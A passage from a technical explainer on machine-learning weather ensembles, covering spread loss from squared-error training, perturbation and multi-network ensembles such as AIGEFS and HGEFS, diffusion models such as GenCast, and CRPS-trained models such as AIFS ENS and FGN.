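Smoothing also shrinks the spread. Say that half the members have starting states from which the storm reaches A with a probability of 70%, and the other half have starting states from which the probability is 30%. A perfectly trained network forecasts 28 hPa at A for the first group and 12 hPa for the second, so the standard deviation of the members is 8 hPa. The real value at A will be either 0 or 40 hPa, with a standard deviation of 20 hPa. The spread is only 40% of what it should be. In general, if $x$ is the starting state,

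$$\text{Var}(y) = \text{Var}\left(E[y\,|\,x]\right) + E\left[\text{Var}(y\,|\,x)\right]$$

which in the example is 400 = 64 + 336. The members sample only the first term, the variation between the averages for different starting states. They miss the second, which is the uncertainty that remains for any one starting state because the state on the grid lacks fine detail. A physics-based member would have a full storm at one place or the other, so the ensemble would include both terms.

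In *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, Lang and Magnusson also attribute the unreliability of such ensembles to smoothing. Chen and colleagues describe a separate fault in single-forecast networks, which amplify very small errors too slowly.

### Three kinds of perturbation for Pangu-Weather

Better-chosen perturbations can make up some of the missing spread. Bülte, Horat and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification for data-driven weather models*, ran Pangu-Weather with 50 members from every day of 2022, up to 186 hours ahead, and compared the forecasts for Europe with ERA5. They tried three kinds of starting state:

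- ERA5 plus independent random noise at every grid point. The noise was only a thousandth of each variable's standard deviation, whereas the developers of FourCastNet, another learned model, had used 300 times as much.
- ERA5 plus a random field, which is the difference between two ERA5 states from the same month in different years, scaled to a fixed total energy. Unlike independent noise, such a field has winds and pressures that fit together as they do in real weather.
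- The 50 perturbed starting states of IFS ENS.

They also trained a small network on the forecasts and outcomes of 2018 to 2021, which turns the single unperturbed Pangu-Weather forecast into a normal distribution. The table gives the CRPS for temperature at 850 hPa, in degrees:

| Method | 6 to 48 hours | 48 to 120 hours | 120 hours and beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS ENS | 0.43 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
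| Pangu-Weather, independent noise | 0.57 | 1.09 | 2.01 |
| Pangu-Weather, IFS ENS starting states | 0.81 | 1.38 | 2.04 |
| Pangu-Weather, random fields | 0.45 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Pangu-Weather, single forecast with statistical correction | 0.41 | 0.79 | 1.48 |

The forecasts that started from the IFS ENS states did poorly partly because ECMWF's operational model differs systematically from ERA5, including in terrain height. They therefore began with a bias relative to the data used to judge them. But their spread was also too small, and it fell during the first 24 hours, even though ECMWF chooses singular vectors for their growth over 48 hours.

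Random fields came within 5 to 7% of IFS ENS, and for 2 m temperature they were 12% better in the first two days. Bülte and colleagues attribute the random fields' advantage over the IFS perturbations to their larger scale, which makes them grow faster at first. But because the random fields come from unrelated dates, they contain no information about where the analysis being perturbed is uncertain. The ensemble also still had too little spread near the surface. Using ERA5 as the truth probably also favours Pangu-Weather, which was trained on it.

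Smoother noise did not solve the problem. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2025) describes two kinds of noise that give nearby points similar values. Bülte and colleagues had tried one of them, Perlin noise, in early tests and found almost no difference from independent noise.

For the first two days, the statistical correction of one forecast beat every ensemble made by perturbing Pangu-Weather. The correction cannot replace an ensemble, because it gives each grid point a separate distribution. A grid operator could get the chance of strong wind in Hamburg and the chance in Copenhagen, but not the chance of both at once.

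### Several networks instead of one

A physics-based ensemble can represent model uncertainty by varying quantities such as the entrainment rate, but no single parameter of a network has a physical meaning. Pangu-Weather's developers gave this as a reason for perturbing only the starting states. They also noted that the parameters depend heavily on chance, such as the random numbers at the start of training and the order of the data. Other researchers use this variation by training the same design several times, so that each run ends with different weights (the values of the parameters) and makes different errors.

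Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Huge Ensembles Part II*, used this method to make a 7,424-member ensemble for each day of summer 2023. Their network is a spherical Fourier neural operator (SFNO), which converts fields into waves on the sphere, as ECMWF's spectral transforms do, and applies learned weights to the waves. They trained 29 copies from scratch on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015, using a 0.25-degree grid and six-hour time steps.

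The starting states use bred vectors, which are made by repeatedly letting a small difference grow and scaling it back. *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024) begins the breeding with smooth noise in the height of the 500 hPa surface and scales the final perturbation to 35% of the network's typical error at 48 hours. It scales the two hemispheres separately beyond 20 degrees of latitude, so that the one with faster growth doesn't take most of the perturbation. Each vector gives two members, one with the vector added and one with it subtracted. The ordinary version has one vector for each of the 29 networks, which gives 58 members. The huge version has 128 vectors for each network, which gives 7,424 members.

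Mahesh and colleagues report that the ensemble performs comparably to operational systems. The tests in Part I showed that individual members kept the same amount of small-scale variation throughout the forecast, so any smoothing by the network does not increase with each step.

Using several networks does not remove the cause of the blurring. With unlimited training data and enough parameters, all 29 networks would produce the same averaged forecast, with half a storm at A and half at B, even though the storm's position would be as uncertain as before. The differences between the networks show how much the training data left undetermined, which need not match the uncertainty of the weather. The designers can adjust the total spread by changing the size of the bred vectors, much as ECMWF does with its singular vectors.

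Training 29 networks takes a lot of computation up front. CW3E, a research centre at the University of California San Diego that studies extreme weather and water, reduces this by training one network and saving its weights at 90 points during training. Combining these with six bred vectors gives 540 members, and a five-day forecast with all 540 takes five minutes on one graphics processor. Weights from a single training run probably resemble one another more than weights from separate runs, so the spread between their forecasts may be smaller.

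### What thousands of members add

By the rule that an ensemble of $M$ members scores worse than an unlimited one by a factor of $1+1/M$, going from 58 to 7,424 members improves the CRPS by only 1.7%. The benefit is in sampling rare events. A 50-member ensemble has a 95% chance of missing an event with a true probability of 0.1%. With 7,424 members, the event appears in about seven on average, and the chance of missing it is below 0.1%.

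If the forecast distribution is normal, the highest of 50 members is typically about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 7,424 is about 3.8. Mahesh and colleagues found members 4 standard deviations from the ensemble mean. They also found that the observed value fell outside the members' range less often than in a small ensemble. In a reliable ensemble of $M$ members, the observation is equally likely to take any rank, so it falls outside the range with probability $2/(M+1)$, which is 3.9% for 50 members and 0.03% for 7,424.

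The 92 days of summer 2023 gave about 683,000 forecasts. ECMWF's two daily 15-day runs take 18 years to produce that many. Researchers can also use such a set to study the weather patterns that lead to extreme events, since it has many examples of events that a 50-member ensemble would rarely contain.

Adding members makes the estimated probability more precise but does not remove errors that the networks share. If all 29 networks underestimate the strongest winds, the estimated probability of those winds will be too low however many members the ensemble has. The 256 members from each network also share that network's errors, so the ensemble samples starting states far more thoroughly than it samples model uncertainty. The rarest probabilities are difficult to test. An event with a true probability of 0.1% at a given place on a given day would occur there about once in three years on average,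 and one summer has only 92 days. Researchers can pool many places, but weather at neighbouring places is not independent.

### How the United States built AIGEFS

In December 2025 the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) made a learned ensemble, AIGEFS, operational alongside its physics-based Global Ensemble Forecast System (GEFS). GEFS has a control member and 30 perturbed members on a grid of about 25 km. An ensemble Kalman filter supplies its starting perturbations, and random changes to the physics represent model uncertainty.

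NOAA's researchers first perturbed only the starting states of a learned model and got too little spread, according to *Understanding Similarities and Differences* (2025), which describes the prototype. To add a second source of variation, they fine-tuned GraphCast, a Google DeepMind network with 36.7 million parameters that had already been trained on ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analyses. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on different data, here mostly NOAA's own analyses from March 2021 to September 2022. It matters because the forecasts start from NOAA's states, and a mismatch between starting states and training data can cause a bias like the one in the Pangu-Weather test.

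During fine-tuning, they saved 30 sets of weights and paired each with one of the 30 perturbed starting states of GEFS. The control uses the standard weights and the unperturbed state. Each of the 31 members therefore has its own starting state and its own network, much as each member of IFS ENS has its own starting state and its own random physics. The operational ensemble follows the same plan (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025, *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*). It runs four times a day on a 0.25-degree grid, forecasts 16 days ahead, and needs about 9% of the computing that GEFS does.

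### How AIGEFS compares with GEFS

The prototype study compared the two ensembles over the contiguous United States for two forecasts, from 27 February and 1 July 2024. Their errors were similar. The learned ensemble had less spread at first, caught up around day 10, and had more after two weeks. Both were under-dispersive before about day 10. Both ensembles had large spread in much the same places, with a correlation of about 0.8 between their spread maps at 850 hPa. But the learned members were smoother than the GEFS members throughout the 16 days.

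Averaging the members also helped less in the learned ensemble. After the first two or three days, the GEFS mean always had a smaller error than the GEFS control. The learned ensemble's mean was often no better than its control, and sometimes worse. The study links this to differences in how nonlinear the two systems are. Blurring is a simpler explanation. A network trained on squared error already produces a control forecast that is close to an average, so further averaging does little to reduce the error.

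Two forecasts over one country are too few to show which ensemble is better, and NOAA's later statements rest on more cases. In October 2025 Wang and colleagues called AIGEFS comparable to GEFS. NOAA's December announcement, reproduced in insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), claimed that early results showed skill extended by 18 to 24 hours. NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* puts the gain at a day, which would make a six-day AIGEFS forecast about as good as a five-day GEFS forecast. None of these statements specifies the variable or score behind it, so the gain could be a day for some upper-air fields and nothing for others. NOAA opened its verification pages to the public on 17 June 2026, according to the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-60* (2026), so users can now check the scores.

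### Why the combined ensemble does better

NOAA also pools the 31 members of GEFS and the 31 of AIGEFS into a 62-member ensemble called HGEFS, which forecasts ten days ahead. Wang and colleagues report that HGEFS beats both GEFS and AIGEFS on the CRPS skill score, the error of the ensemble mean and the ratio of spread to error for all major fields, including temperature and wind near the ground.

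The larger number of members explains little of this. Doubling an ensemble from 31 to 62 lowers the CRPS by only 1.6%. NOAA credits the combination of two different modelling systems, and simple arithmetic shows how that can help. Suppose that the means of both ensembles have a typical error of 2 degrees, that the two errors have a correlation of 0.8, and that each ensemble has a spread of 1.6 degrees. The mean of the pooled ensemble then has a squared error of

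$$\frac{2^2+2^2+2\times0.8\times2\times2}{4} = 3.6$$

instead of 4, because the two errors partly cancel. The members of the two ensembles also scatter around different means, which adds to the spread. If the means are $d$ apart, pooling increases the variance by $d^2/4$, which averages 0.4 here. The variance rises from 2.56 to 2.96, so the ratio of spread to error goes from 0.80 to 0.91.

Pooling improves the ratio only if both ensembles have too little spread, as they did before day 10 in the prototype study. If each had exactly the right spread, pooling would still reduce the error but would give the combined ensemble too much spread.

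The prototype study found less benefit from the learned members. At each grid point, it compared the member closest to the analysis from each ensemble, and the GEFS member was usually at least as close as the learned one. The study concluded that the learned ensemble added little information. However, this test favours the ensemble with more spread, because its members cover a wider range. It does not measure how much the errors of the two ensemble means cancel, which is the source of the pooled ensemble's gain.

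HGEFS predicts hurricane tracks better than GEFS but hurricane intensity less well. A cyclone's track depends mainly on the large-scale winds that steer it, which a smooth forecast can get right, but its intensity depends on steep gradients near its centre, which blurring weakens. NOAA had a similar problem with AIGFS, the single learned forecast that it also fine-tuned from GraphCast. According to NOAA's *Change Log* (2025), it changed the training to include an error measure based on waves instead of grid points, to avoid the double penalty. Together with changes to how training weights the different levels of the atmosphere, this made the intensity forecasts as good as those of the physics-based single forecast.

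Sudden changes are another weak point. Collier tested the US ensembles on ramp events, the rapid rises and falls in generation that grid operators have to plan for. The range of the 62 HGEFS members included 92 to 97% of these events, compared with 85 to 89% for GEFS. But GEFS had the lowest CRPS at every lead time, and HGEFS had the highest. The fine-tuning did not help here, since an ensemble with GraphCast's original weights did better than AIGEFS.

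## Learned models that generate members by diffusion

A network trained on squared error forecasts the average of the possible outcomes, so its forecasts are blurred, and they stay blurred when its inputs are perturbed. A diffusion model, the type of model used in many image generators, instead draws one possible outcome at random, and repeated draws form an ensemble.

### How a diffusion model draws a sample

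In training, developers take a past weather state, add random noise to it, and adjust a network to recover the original. The network also receives the weather that came before and the noise level $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the added noise. The level ranges from almost nothing to so much that no trace of the state is visible. To make a forecast, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. In its simplest form, each step is

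$$z_{i+1} = D_i + \frac{\sigma_{i+1}}{\sigma_i}\,(z_i - D_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the noisy state at noise level $\sigma_i$, and $D_i$ is the network's estimate of the noise-free state. The difference $z_i - D_i$ is the estimated noise, which the step scales down to the next noise level.

Take again the storm that is equally likely to reach place A or place B, with a central pressure 40 hPa below its surroundings. Let +1 stand for a storm at A and −1 for a storm at B. The estimate with the smallest squared error is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by how well each fits the noisy value $z$, and it works out at $\tanh(z/\sigma^2)$. Suppose the noise level starts at 10 and the first random draw is 6:

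| Noise level | Noisy value | Network's estimate | Estimated storm at A and at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.00 | 0.06 | 21 and 19 hPa |
| 3 | 1.84 | 0.20 | 24 and 16 hPa |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 33 and 7 hPa |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 40 and 0 hPa |

The first estimate is close to the blurred forecast, which has half a storm at each place. As the noise shrinks, the value fits one outcome much better than the other, and the model ends with a full storm at A. A first draw of −6 would have ended with a full storm at B. If the current weather made A 70% likely, the estimates would shift towards A, and with enough steps about 70% of the draws would end there.

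The intermediate steps are essential because a single jump from level 10 to zero would return the first estimate, which is the blurred forecast. Two steps, from 10 to 1 and then to zero, would give about 31 hPa at A and 9 hPa at B.

### GenCast's training and sampling

*GenCast*, from Google DeepMind, was the first learned ensemble to beat IFS ENS on most scores at a comparable resolution. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) describes its final version. Each weather state has 84 fields on a 0.25-degree grid, about 87 million numbers. The network receives two states 12 hours apart, because the fields describe the atmosphere only partly and two states gave better forecasts than one.

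The model draws the change over the next 12 hours, $Z$, with each variable scaled to a standard deviation of 1. (For precipitation it draws the amount itself.) If $\epsilon$ is random noise with standard deviation 1, the network's output is

$$Y = D(Z+\sigma\epsilon;\ X^{t-1},X^{t-2},\sigma)$$

where $X^{t-1}$ and $X^{t-2}$ are the two input states. Training minimises the average of

$$\lambda(\sigma)\,\frac{1}{GJ}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\sum_{j=1}^{J} w_j\,a_g\,(Y_{g,j}-Z_{g,j})^2$$

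over past dates, noise levels and draws of noise. The sums run over the $G$ grid points and the $J$ fields. The weights $a_g$, $w_j$ and $\lambda(\sigma)$ depend on the area a grid point covers, the field and the noise level. This is still a squared error, as in the training of single-forecast networks. The difference is that the network also sees a noisy version of the answer.

The 12-hour step avoids an inconsistency in ERA5, which assimilates observations in 12-hour windows from 21 to 09 UTC and from 09 to 21 UTC. Two states six hours apart can fall in the same window or in neighbouring ones, and the changes between them are more varied when the windows differ. Two states 12 hours apart always fall in neighbouring windows, so the network does not have to learn a mixture of two distributions.

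Points on a latitude-longitude grid crowd together near the poles, so independent noise at every point would have too much fine detail there. GenCast therefore builds its noise from waves on the sphere, with equal strength at every scale the grid can represent. This gave a small but consistent improvement.

To make a forecast, GenCast starts at a noise level of 80, where the noise is 80 times as large as a typical 12-hour change. The 20 levels follow

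$$\sigma_i = \left(80^{1/7} + \frac{i}{19}\left(0.03^{1/7}-80^{1/7}\right)\right)^{7}$$

for $i$ from 0 to 19. The level falls to 62 after one step, about 3.7 after ten and 0.03 after 19, and the 20th step removes the rest. Each step except the last uses the network twice, the second time partway through the step, which follows the path more accurately than the simple formula above. GenCast also adds a little fresh noise before each of the first 14 steps, for extra randomness.

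The model adds the finished change to the latest state to get the state 12 hours later. It then takes the two most recent states as input, draws new noise and repeats the process. A 15-day forecast takes 30 of these steps. Each member is a separate run with different noise. In the published version, every member starts from the same two ERA5 states, so all of the spread comes from the noise. The 2023 version also added perturbations from ERA5's small EDA, but they made little difference to skill. Smooth random fields improved an ensemble made with GraphCast but made GenCast worse, except at the smallest sizes tested.

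### Why the members are sharp

In the last sampling steps, the network averages only over outcomes consistent with both the current weather and an almost noise-free state. These outcomes differ very little, so their average is not blurred.

Price and colleagues tested this by training the same kind of network on squared error, also with 12-hour steps, and perturbing its starting states with random fields. In forecasts of Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in October 2019, GenCast's members had about as much fine detail as ERA5 one day and 15 days ahead, while the perturbed network's members were blurred at both ranges. The perturbed network's ensemble also had substantially too little spread, and GenCast had the better CRPS on 99% of the variables, heights and lead times tested. Since the architecture and time step were the same, diffusion is probably the reason for most of the difference.

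Sharp members also make quantities calculated from the forecast more accurate. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 10 m/s from the west or from the east, the average wind is zero, and so is the speed calculated from it, although the real speed is 10 m/s. GraphCast had a large negative bias in wind speed for this reason, and GenCast had almost none.

### AIFS-Diffusion and ArchesWeatherGen

ECMWF also used diffusion in its first learned ensemble, AIFS-Diffusion, an experimental system run in real time from 2024. Alexe and colleagues describe it as the AIFS network trained to remove noise, on a grid of about one degree (111 km). It generates the change in the atmosphere over 12 hours in 20 denoising steps. ECMWF fine-tuned it on its operational analyses and ran 51 members twice a day.

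Unlike the published GenCast, AIFS-Diffusion starts its members from the perturbed states of IFS ENS, including the singular vectors. Its control member starts from the unperturbed analysis but still uses random noise, so it is one possible outcome rather than a best single forecast. In late April 2024, both ensembles predicted a damaging cold spell near Troyes in France eight to ten days ahead.

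Couairon, Singh and colleagues (2026) reason in *ArchesWeatherGen* that the weather 24 hours ahead is nearly determined by the current weather, so a generative model spends most of its training learning the average outcome. A network trained with squared error learns that average with less computation. They therefore trained four such networks on a 1.5-degree grid and averaged their forecasts. They then trained a generative network to generate the residual, the difference between the actual weather and this average. ArchesWeatherGen produces a member's next state by adding a randomly drawn residual to the average forecast.

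The generative network uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. *Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* (2025) explains it as learning a field of velocities that carries random noise to realistic data. In the common version, training takes a noise sample $z_0$ and a real example $z_1$, picks a point on the straight line between them, $z_s = (1-s)z_0 + s z_1$, and minimises

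$$E\,\left\|v(z_s,s) - (z_1 - z_0)\right\|^2$$

To draw a sample, the model starts from noise and follows the velocity $v$ in small steps from $s=0$ to $s=1$.

The squared-error networks partly memorise their training data, so the residuals the generative network learns from are smaller than those on new dates. If the typical residual is 0.8 degrees in training and 1 degree in real use, the generative network learns to produce about 20% too little spread. Couairon and colleagues reduced this effect by fine-tuning the generative network on 2019, a year the squared-error networks had not seen, and by scaling the noise. The resulting ensemble's spread was only slightly too small, similar to that of IFS ENS.

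An older type of diffusion model with the same network design had a spread-error ratio of only 0.7 at 24 hours and 0.88 at ten days, and its CRPS was about 4% worse. It lacked both flow matching and the two corrections, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed to the improvement.

### Counting the network passes

Sampling each forecast step takes many passes through the network, which must run in sequence because each pass depends on the one before. Different members can run at the same time on separate processors.

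| Model | Forecast step | Passes per step | Steps in 15 days | Passes per 15-day member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast | 12 hours | 39 | 30 | 1,170 |
| AIFS-Diffusion | 12 hours | at least 20 | 30 | at least 600 |
| AIFS ENS | 6 hours | 1 | 60 | 60 |

A GenCast member takes almost 20 times as many passes as an AIFS ENS member, and an AIFS-Diffusion member takes at least 10 times as many. GenCast's longer forecast step reduces the number of passes, which would be 2,340 with six-hour steps. The compute per pass varies between models because their networks and grids differ, but for a given network, total compute rises in proportion to the number of passes.

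### Why ECMWF replaced diffusion

In July 2025 ECMWF made AIFS ENS operational, using a network trained directly on a version of the CRPS. Lang and Magnusson prefer this approach to diffusion because it needs one network pass per forecast step, can be trained on forecasts of many steps, and gave more accurate forecasts in ECMWF's tests.

The second reason follows largely from the first. A network trained only on single steps always receives real analyses, but in a forecast it receives its own output, and small errors can build up. To train against this, developers run a forecast of several steps and trace its errors back through every pass. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) did this in *AIFS-CRPS* for forecasts of up to 72 hours, which take 12 passes per member but would take 234 with GenCast's sampler. Couairon and colleagues call the straightforward version of such training impracticable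 for diffusion.

It is less clear how much diffusion models lose by training on single steps. GenCast was trained only on 12-hour steps and still gave stable, skilful forecasts for 15 days. Larsson, Landelius and colleagues (2025) found in *Diffusion-LAM* that their regional model for the Nordic countries also stayed stable without multi-step training. But its members had too little spread, especially later in the 57-hour forecasts, and the researchers suspected a fault in how the model runs on its own output.

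The evidence on accuracy is also limited. Lang and Magnusson give no figures for the tests. Alexe and colleagues' earlier comparison found that both methods produced skilful and well-calibrated forecasts, but it covered only three months of 2019, with eight members per ensemble on a one-degree grid. The number of passes is therefore the clearest reason for the change. Google DeepMind also later developed a score-trained model, and used GenCast as its baseline in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025).

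### Sampling in fewer steps

Price and colleagues had suggested cutting the number of passes by distillation, which trains a second network, the student, to reproduce the results of the full sampler, the teacher, in fewer passes. Yang, Briant and colleagues (2026) applied it to the one-degree version of GenCast in *Diffusion Distillation for Efficient Weather Ensembles*. Their student starts as a copy of the teacher's network and turns one draw of noise into a complete forecast step in one pass instead of 39. A 15-day member takes 30 passes, half as many as AIFS ENS.

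For each training date, they draw $M$ forecasts $s_m$ from the student and $N$ forecasts $t_n$ from the teacher, and minimise

$$\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m}\sum_{n}\left\|s_m-t_n\right\| - \frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{m}\sum_{l\neq m}\left\|s_m-s_l\right\|$$

This loss is the fair CRPS with distances between whole weather states replacing distances between single values, and the teacher's forecasts replacing the observation. The first term pulls the student towards the teacher, and the second keeps the student's forecasts apart from one another. A further term penalises the error of the student's mean against the actual weather, so that the student does not simply copy the teacher's errors. This penalty applies to the mean because applying it to each member could reduce the spread.

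In ten-day forecasts with 25 members, the student closely matched the teacher's CRPS and kept most of the teacher's spread. Students trained by two established distillation methods had too little spread, and their CRPS worsened faster with lead time. The test covered only 12 start dates, from July to December 2022, and one typhoon, so it is weak evidence about rare events. Training takes a lot of compute because every teacher forecast still needs 39 passes per step.

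Other developers train models to sample in fewer steps. The model in *Marchuk* (2026) works on compressed weather fields and produces four forecast days at a time with relatively few sampling steps. *Tyche* (2026) presents a flow model that needs only one step, and describes an earlier model, Swift, as a diffusion-style model that its developers trained further to sample in a single pass.

A more direct solution is to train the network to produce random samples of the noise-free state instead of estimating its average. *Just Weather Scoring* (2026) describes such networks, called distributional diffusion models, which developers train with a proper score. In the storm example, such a network would return a full storm at A or at B even at the highest noise level, whereas an ordinary diffusion network returns half a storm at each. In principle, one pass is then enough, and further passes can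 refine the result. With a single pass, the network turns noise and the current weather directly into a member, as AIFS ENS does.

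## Learned models trained on a probabilistic score

ECMWF trained AIFS ENS by running its network several times on the same past case, with different random numbers each time, and scoring the results as a small ensemble. Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and academic researchers have since built ensembles in much the same way.

### One training step

Lang and colleagues used this procedure for AIFS-CRPS, the research version of AIFS ENS:

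1. Take a past date and give the network the ERA5 states for that time and for six hours earlier.
2. Run the network twice with the same weights but different random numbers, which gives two forecasts of the state six hours later.
3. At every grid point and for every variable, compute the CRPS of this two-member ensemble against the ERA5 state for the later time, and average the results.
4. Work out how a small change in each weight would change the average, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.

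The researchers repeated this hundreds of thousands of times with different dates. No step specifies how large the ensemble spread should be. The network learns this from the score, even though each date has only one real outcome.

With two members $x_1$ and $x_2$ and the real value $y$, the fair CRPS simplifies to

$$\tfrac12\left(|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|-|x_1-x_2|\right)$$

With two members, the score is zero if the real value lies between them, and otherwise it is the distance from the real value to the nearer member. If the members forecast 10 and 14 degrees, the score is 0 for a real value of 13 degrees and 3 for a real value of 17.

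It may seem that the network could get a perfect score by always placing its members far apart. It cannot, because the members differ only in their random numbers and are therefore independent draws from one distribution. If that distribution is very wide, both members often land on the same side of the real value, and a long way from it. Suppose that the temperatures that could follow from a given state have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The average score then depends on the members' distribution as follows:

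| Error in the members' mean | Members' standard deviation | Average fair CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.60 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.22 |
| 0 | 2 | 1.13 |
| 0 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 8 | 2.07 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.67 |

The score is lowest when both the mean and the spread are right. A network trained on squared error would fall in the top row because it always forecasts the average outcome.

### Why two members are enough

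Two members make a very poor forecast for any single date, but they are enough for training, which only requires a score that is right on average. The average of the fair CRPS does not depend on the number of members, and the chance errors in individual scores largely cancel over many dates and over the 542,080 points of the quarter-degree grid.

The ordinary CRPS would not work with so few members, because it favours members that are too close together. In the example above, the right standard deviation is 2 degrees. Training on each version of the score would lead to these values instead:

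| Score used in training | With 2 members | With 4 members |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CRPS | 0.76 | 1.25 |
| Almost fair CRPS | 1.90 | 1.95 |
| Fair CRPS | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The almost fair CRPS is Lang and colleagues' remedy for the weakness of the fair score, which with two members ignores one of them whenever the other equals the real value exactly. Exact matches are more likely in training than they sound, because developers save computing time by using 16-bit numbers, which hold only about three significant digits. Lang and colleagues therefore combine 95% of the fair score with 5% of the ordinary one:

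$$\text{afCRPS} = 0.95\,\text{fCRPS} + 0.05\,\text{CRPS}$$

If the real value is 13 degrees and the members forecast 13 and 40, the fair score is 0 and the almost fair score is 0.34. This small penalty pulls the stray member back, but the almost fair score also introduces a slight bias towards too little spread, about 5% in the example with two members. Other developers have trained successfully on the plain fair score with two members, so its weakness does not always make training fail.

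Training with more members makes each estimate of the score less noisy, but computation grows in proportion. Lang and colleagues used four members for the one-degree version of AIFS-CRPS and two for the quarter-degree version, to limit computation. ECMWF's user guide lists four for AIFS ENS, but Lang and Magnusson report two for the operational model, which matches the quarter-degree research version.

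### How AIFS ENS works

The AIFS ENS network has three parts and 229 million parameters. The encoder condenses the weather from a grid of about 30 km onto an internal grid of about 110 km, which has 40,320 points with 1,024 numbers at each point. The processor has 16 layers, each of which updates every point using information from a band of latitudes around it. The decoder converts the result back to the original grid.

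The randomness enters in the processor. For each member and each six-hour step, the model draws new, independent random numbers $\xi$ at every point of the internal grid. A small network converts them into a scale $a$ and a shift $b$ for each layer. A processor layer normally begins by standardising the numbers $h$ at each point, which means subtracting their mean $\bar h$ and dividing by their standard deviation $s_h$. In AIFS ENS it then applies the random scale and shift:

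$$h' = a(\xi)\,\frac{h-\bar h}{s_h} + b(\xi)$$

The random numbers have no pattern of their own. Training determines how strongly they affect each layer, and the later layers spread their effects to neighbouring points.

Training went through four stages:

| Stage | Data | Forecast length in training | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ERA5, 1979–2017 | 6 hours | 300,000 |
| 2 | ERA5, 1979–2017 | 12 hours | 60,000 |
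| 3 | ERA5, 1979–2017 | 18 hours, rising to 72 | about 45,000 |
| 4 | ECMWF's operational analyses, 2016–2023 | rising to 72 hours | not given |

From the second stage on, each member continues from its own output with fresh random numbers, and the score covers every step. The network also receives a label marking whether its input is a real analysis or its own forecast. The weight updates were 1,000 times smaller in the third stage than at the start of the first, so training on long forecasts only refined what the network had already learned.

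Lang and colleagues weighted errors at each height in proportion to the air pressure there, so an error at 50 hPa counted one twentieth as much as one at 1,000 hPa. They link this weighting to forecasts that were worse than those of IFS ENS at 100 hPa and higher altitudes.

During training, all members start from the same ERA5 state, so the random numbers must represent all the uncertainty in the outcome, including the part due to errors in that state. In operation, the 50 perturbed members start from the perturbed states of IFS ENS, according to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*. The ensemble therefore includes part of the initial uncertainty twice. The control also uses random numbers, as in AIFS-Diffusion, but it starts from the unperturbed analysis, which makes it better than the other members by perhaps 6 to 12 hours of lead time.

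### Errors left behind by moving weather

A network that forecasts the change in the weather has trouble moving small features. If a narrow band of wind 10 m/s stronger than its surroundings moves, the network has to add 10 m/s at the new place and subtract exactly 10 m/s at the old one. If it subtracts only 9.5 m/s, an excess of 0.5 m/s remains at the old place and carries into the next step.

In early versions of AIFS-CRPS these remnants built up. In a 300-hour forecast, the contour lines of the 500 hPa height field became visibly wiggly. Lang and colleagues solved this by smoothing the current state before adding the forecast change:

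$$x_{t+1} = U(D(x_t)) + f(x_t)$$

Here $D$ converts the state to a grid with roughly 300 km spacing, $U$ converts it back, and $f$ is the network's output. This smoothing removes small features from the old state, so the network no longer has to cancel them and only has to create them in their new places. Some excess small-scale variation remained, but it stopped growing with lead time.

### Version 2

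ECMWF had to introduce version 2 of AIFS ENS together with Cycle 50r1 of its physics-based model, on 12 May 2026, because AIFS ENS starts from that model's analyses. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that errors in 2 m temperature rose by up to 20% when version 1 of AIFS started from the new analyses. ECMWF fine-tuned version 2 on operational analyses from 2018 to 2024 and on the few months of 2024 for which it had test analyses from Cycle 50r1. This removed the loss of skill, except for a small loss in Arctic 2 m temperature that probably remained because the test analyses included little winter data. A learned model that starts from another model's analyses may need retraining whenever that model changes substantially.

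Version 2 also forecasts ocean waves and snow cover, and it adds a level at 10 hPa in the stratosphere. Its decoder has more connections between the internal grid and the output grid. The model now keeps variables within physical limits, for example by preventing negative rainfall, which reduces the false traces of rain that version 1 produced in dry regions. ECMWF replaced the smoothing of the current state with a new training loss that scores large and small features separately.

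ECMWF says the ERA5 training period for version 2 is 1979 to 2022 and describes this training stage as unchanged from version 1. However, Lang and Magnusson give 1979 to 2017 for version 1.

### Other ways to add randomness

Google DeepMind's FGN (functional generative network) uses far fewer random numbers. AIFS ENS draws new ones at every point of its internal grid, whereas FGN draws only 32 for the entire globe at each six-hour step. As in AIFS ENS, they set the scales and shifts in the network's layers, but the scales and shifts are the same everywhere. This is equivalent to making a slightly different network for each member and step. If $\theta^*$ holds the average weights and $\epsilon$ the random numbers, the weights are

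$$\theta = \theta^* + \Delta\,\epsilon$$

where training determines the matrix $\Delta$ as well as $\theta^*$.

In ECMWF's tests of SPP, perturbations that were constant across the globe and in time did badly. FGN also uses a global perturbation, but it draws new random numbers at every step, and a change in its weights has different effects in different weather. These differences may explain why a global perturbation works in FGN.

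FGN also uses four separately trained networks, each with about 180 million parameters, to represent uncertainty that the training data did not resolve. Each network produces a quarter of the members from start to finish. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* reports that one of the networks produced some unstable forecasts in testing, so Google DeepMind trained a replacement from a different random start.

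NeuralGCM, an earlier Google model, is a hybrid in which a conventional solver calculates the large-scale motion of the air and a neural network replaces the parametrisations. Its ensemble version, also trained on the CRPS, adds random fields to the learned part, so its structure resembles that of a physics-based ensemble with random physics.

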